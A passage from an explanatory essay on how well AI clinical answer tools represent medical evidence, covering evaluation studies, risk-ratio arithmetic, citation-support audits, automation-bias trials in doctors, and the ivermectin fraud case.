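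Physicians took a median of about two minutes to submit their ratings, too little time to look up the trials. OpenEvidence's biggest lead, 38.8 points, was for the quality of its sources, even though the physicians in that analysis saw the answers without their citations. OpenEvidence also supplied the questions and sent out the surveys, under a plan it had agreed with the researchers. Its lead on accuracy shrank to 14.1 points on questions from HealthBench, a benchmark developed elsewhere. The ratings are good evidence that doctors like OpenEvidence's answers, but weaker evidence that the answers are faithful to the trials.

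In *Promise or Precaution*, a much smaller study, 11 clinicians in six countries ran searches on ten common conditions and rated the results themselves. The clinicians, who were also the study's authors, rated about 88% of the results completely or almost entirely accurate. They gave lower marks for comprehensiveness (73%) and for argument and evidence (75%).

### The arithmetic of a treatment decision

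A risk ratio is a relative measure. To decide whether a treatment is worthwhile, a doctor also needs the absolute benefit, which depends on how common the outcome is without treatment:

Deaths prevented per 1,000 = deaths per 1,000 without treatment × (1 − RR)

In the Bangladeshi cord-care trial, 28.3 of every 1,000 babies given dry cord care died. With the pooled RR of 0.75 from the three Asian trials, chlorhexidine would prevent 28.3 × 0.25 = 7.075 deaths per 1,000. The number needed to treat is therefore 1,000 ÷ 7.075, or about 141 babies for each death prevented.

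If a summary changes "RR 0.75" to "a 75% reduction", the calculated benefit becomes 28.3 × 0.75, or about 21 fewer deaths per 1,000, and the number needed to treat falls to 47. The treatment then looks three times as effective as it is, even though the figure 75 matches the source.

| What the reader believes | Deaths without treatment, per 1,000 | Deaths prevented, per 1,000 | Babies treated per death prevented |
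|---|---|---|---|
| RR 0.75 | 28.3 | 7.1 | 141 |
| "A 75% reduction" | 28.3 | 21.2 | 47 |
| RR 0.88 (all five community trials) | 28.3 | 3.4 | 294 |
| RR 0.75, in a safer setting | 3 | 0.75 | 1,333 |

The last row assumes a place where only 3 in 1,000 newborns die. If a summary correctly reported "25% fewer deaths" but left out the trial's setting, a doctor there could expect to prevent one death for every 141 babies treated, when the true number would be 1,333. That is a larger error than misreading the risk ratio. The 1,333 figure also assumes that the relative effect would be the same in both places, which is doubtful for an antiseptic when births are already clean.

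Omitting a certainty rating doesn't change the best estimate, but it hides how wrong that estimate could be. For the five-trial result, the confidence interval runs from 0.73 to 1.05, so treating 100,000 babies might result in anywhere from about 760 fewer deaths to about 140 more. The low certainty rating means that even this range may be too narrow. A health ministry that read "reduces deaths" instead of "may reduce deaths" could fund cord cleansing ahead of a programme with a smaller but well-established benefit.

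A summary that omits a harm can reverse a treatment decision even if every number it reports is correct. Suppose a drug prevents 7 strokes per 1,000 patients and causes 5 serious bleeds. Most patients might accept that risk. In patients with a history of stomach ulcers, the drug might prevent the same number of strokes but cause 20 serious bleeds, and a doctor would probably advise against it. A summary that mentioned only the strokes would make the drug look like a good choice for both groups.

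### Whether citations support the sentences they follow

Answer tools usually cite sources so that readers can check for errors like these, but a working link shows only that the source exists. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates the source's existence from two other things a reader needs to know: whether it supports the claim, and whether it suits the patient and the decision.

In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) put 800 medical questions to seven language models. They used a program called SourceCheckup to compare individual statements in the answers with the sources the models cited, about 58,000 pairs in all. A language model made the comparisons, and doctors independently checked a sample of its judgements.

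Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers contained at least one statement that the cited sources didn't fully support. GPT-4o did better when it could search the web, but about 30% of its statements were still unsupported, and nearly half its answers weren't fully supported. If the unsupported statements had been scattered at random, an answer with five statements would have been fully supported only 17% of the time (0.7⁵), yet just over half the answers were. The unsupported statements were therefore probably concentrated in certain answers, so a reader who checks one statement learns something about the others in the same answer.

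An unsupported statement may still be true, because a model can cite the wrong page for a correct fact. The models in that study are also old.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, set 14 newer models a stricter task. They gave each model sections from four US guidelines on heart disease prevention, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes, and asked it 222 questions that a language model had written from those guidelines. The model had to follow every clinical claim with an exact quotation. A program checked the quotations against the guidelines, and a language model then judged whether they supported the whole claim. Five of the models show the range of results:

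| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims at least partly supported | Claims fully supported | Fully supported after a search for better quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 98.9% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 97.3% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

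Most models quoted accurately but often quoted too little. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to almost every claim, but fewer than four in ten quotations supported the whole claim. In most of the other cases, the researchers found the missing support when they searched the same sections of the guideline again, so the low score mainly reflects incomplete quotation rather than invented facts.

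A quotation that supports only part of a claim can still mislead a busy reader. Suppose a tool wrote that cord cleansing "reduces newborn deaths and is safe in hospitals" and quoted a real, relevant sentence about deaths. A doctor who glanced at the quotation might not notice that it didn't mention safety or hospitals. The test was also easier than ordinary use, since the models were given the right guideline sections and didn't have to weigh conflicting trials.

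Some doctors are reassured when an answer has references. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study, American and Dutch primary care physicians described checking answers against their own knowledge and gut feeling, or looking at which sources the tool had used. A doctor relying on gut feeling will notice an absurd dose but is much less likely to notice a risk ratio from the wrong arm of a trial.

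### What doctors do with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

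Doctors who received only correct advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some wrong advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points across all six cases. If the wrong advice affected only the three cases where it appeared, the loss in those cases was about 28 points.

The researchers attribute this to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion over other information. But both groups had ChatGPT, so the doctors given flawed advice in three cases also missed out on correct advice in those cases, which may explain some of the gap. A third group without AI would have shown how much the errors and the missing correct advice each contributed.

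Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, thePERCENTAGE fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Users might stop trusting a real product that was wrong 30% of the time, so these figures may not apply to everyday practice. But clinicians asking about another specialty also lack some of the experience that helped the radiologists.

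Neither experiment tested whether links to sources help. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built a tool that answers questions about skin disease using guidelines, textbooks and case reports, which it cites. Forty-six doctors in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw the tool's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answer.

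With the clinical answer tool, the accuracy of treatment decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of 736 decisions, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

What happened when the tool was wrong depended heavily on the citations. In 48 decisions, a doctor had started with the right answer and the tool had disagreed:

| Doctor's view of the citations | Kept the correct answer | Abandoned it |
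|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the tool's answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| None supported it | 23 of 25 (92%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Reading the sources protected doctors from the tool's wrong answers when they could see that the citations didn't support those answers. When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, most doctors who had started with a correct one gave it up. When the tool was right, doctors who had started with a wrong answer adopted the correct one 77% of the time if a citation seemed to support it, and 34% of the time if none did.

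These comparisons don't prove that the citations changed the doctors' minds, because Chanda and colleagues didn't assign supportive and unsupportive citations at random. A doctor who already found the tool's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. The study also had no version of the tool without citations, so it can't show whether citations are better than none.

*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice didn't remove the effect. All these experiments concerned diagnosis or exam-style questions. None tested what clinicians do with a summary that names the right treatment but exaggerates its benefit, an error that may be harder to notice than a wrong diagnosis.

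### Ivermectin and the trial that should not have counted

Doctors had an example of distorted evidence before these tools existed. In 2020 and 2021, researchers tested ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, as a treatment for COVID-19, and several early meta-analyses suggested that it saved lives. *Ivermectin under scrutiny* describes one that claimed a significant reduction in deaths while rating every study at high risk of bias and the evidence as very low quality. Another meta-analysis, by Roman and colleagues, found no reduction in deaths among patients with mostly mild disease.

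One of the trials behind the favourable results was an Egyptian study that Elgazzar and colleagues had posted as a preprint on Research Square. The site withdrew it on 14 July 2021 after receiving evidence of plagiarism and of anomalies in the data. In August, Cruciani and colleagues submitted a review that still included the trial. They explained in a later *Correction* that they hadn't known about the withdrawal. Another team retracted its published meta-analysis and planned to resubmit it without the trial.

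Cruciani and colleagues followed the usual procedure, assessing the risk of bias with a standard checklist and rating the certainty of the evidence as low or very low. The checklist could not have exposed the trial, because it relies on what investigators report about their methods, and someone who invents patients can also describe perfect randomisation. The certainty rating did give readers a warning, but a summary that reported "ivermectin reduced deaths" without "very low certainty" would have omitted it.

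Finding the problem required data on individual patients. For *Ivermectin for the prevention of COVID-19* (2022), Hill, Mirchandani and colleagues used Cochrane's risk-of-bias tool and also examined raw data where they could get it. Of four prevention trials, they judged one potentially fraudulent and two at high risk of bias. They found no significant effect on confirmed infections.

A later meta-analysis, *The role of ivermectin in the prevention and treatment of SARS-CoV-2 infection*, found no clear reduction in deaths among people already infected. The risk ratio was 0.94 (0.74 to 1.20) in hospital patients and 0.88 (0.55 to 1.42) in outpatients. The reviewers rated 30 of their 40 studies at low risk of bias, so the change from the early results reflects better trials as well as the removal of a bad one.

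An answer tool that checked each source against a list of withdrawn papers would have caught the Egyptian trial in August 2021, when human reviewers missed it. Before 14 July, though, a tool using only the preprint would have had no more evidence of a problem than Cruciani's team had, and it could have spread the result to many more doctors.

### The case for using these tools

A fair test of an answer tool compares it with what the clinician would do without it. A doctor with a question about another specialty and ten minutes between patients may rely on memory or a colleague instead of reading a systematic review. In Chanda and colleagues' study, unaided doctors were wrong 29% of the time in their own specialty.

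Other trials had similar results. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care decisions than those without it, but took longer. Meta-analyses from 2026 also found that clinicians with a language model did better on average at several diagnostic tasks, but the size of the gain varied and the studies often had a high risk of bias.

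Clinicians using the tool don't reliably outperform the tool alone. On the 192 questions for which Chanda and colleagues reported the tool's accuracy, it got 87.5% right, compared with 82.6% for the doctors who used it on the wider set. Multiple-choice questions already contain the relevant facts, some of which real patients leave out, so this result isn't a good argument for removing the doctor.

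Out-of-date reviews can also mislead doctors. A doctor who relied in 2018 on Cochrane's 2015 review of patent foramen ovale closure would have missed the favourable results of 2017. An old review can also be too favourable. At a baseline of 28.3 deaths per 1,000 babies, Cochrane's 2015 risk ratio for cord care (0.81) implies one death prevented for every 186 babies treated, while the 2026 pool of five trials (0.88) implies one for every 294. A tool that found new trials between updates and read them correctly would therefore be valuable.

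SciConBench's agents gained little from searching when they could not access the published reviews, and OpenEvidence had access to those reviews when it scored better. The evidence for using OpenEvidence is therefore strongest when there is a good, recent review that the clinician would not otherwise have found.

### Cochrane's position and the limits of official rules

Soares-Weiser (2026), Cochrane's chief executive, writes in *Why evidence synthesis matters in the age of AI* that tens of thousands of people reach Cochrane's plain-language summaries through AI platforms, and that many never click through to the original. She worries that AI tools invent information and misstate how certain the evidence is, and argues that systematic reviews remain the most reliable way to find out whether a treatment works.

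Part of her case rests on weak evidence. She cites a finding that half of the answers five chatbots gave to medical questions were problematic. *When fluency outpaces provenance* describes what appears to be the same audit and notes that its prompts were adversarial, so it is a poor guide to ordinary use. Her concern about readers who never open the source is better founded, because they won't know a finding was qualified with "may" unless the summary keeps the word.

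In October 2026, Cochrane's *World Evidence-based Healthcare Day focuses on evidence and AI* promoted a campaign for AI that will "support, rather than replace, human judgement and expertise". The rules that Cochrane adopted alongside RAISE are more specific, but they apply to the people who write its reviews, not to a company whose tool summarises a finished review for a doctor.

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) commissions reviews that inform national guidelines. In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, Hempel, Sysawang and colleagues (2026) tested models from 2023 on 25 background questions from these reviews. Two experts found few factual errors in the answers, but they often couldn't verify the citations. Newer models would probably cite better. The experts typically needed between 10 minutes and an hour to check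 each answer, and the researchers concluded that human expertise remained essential.
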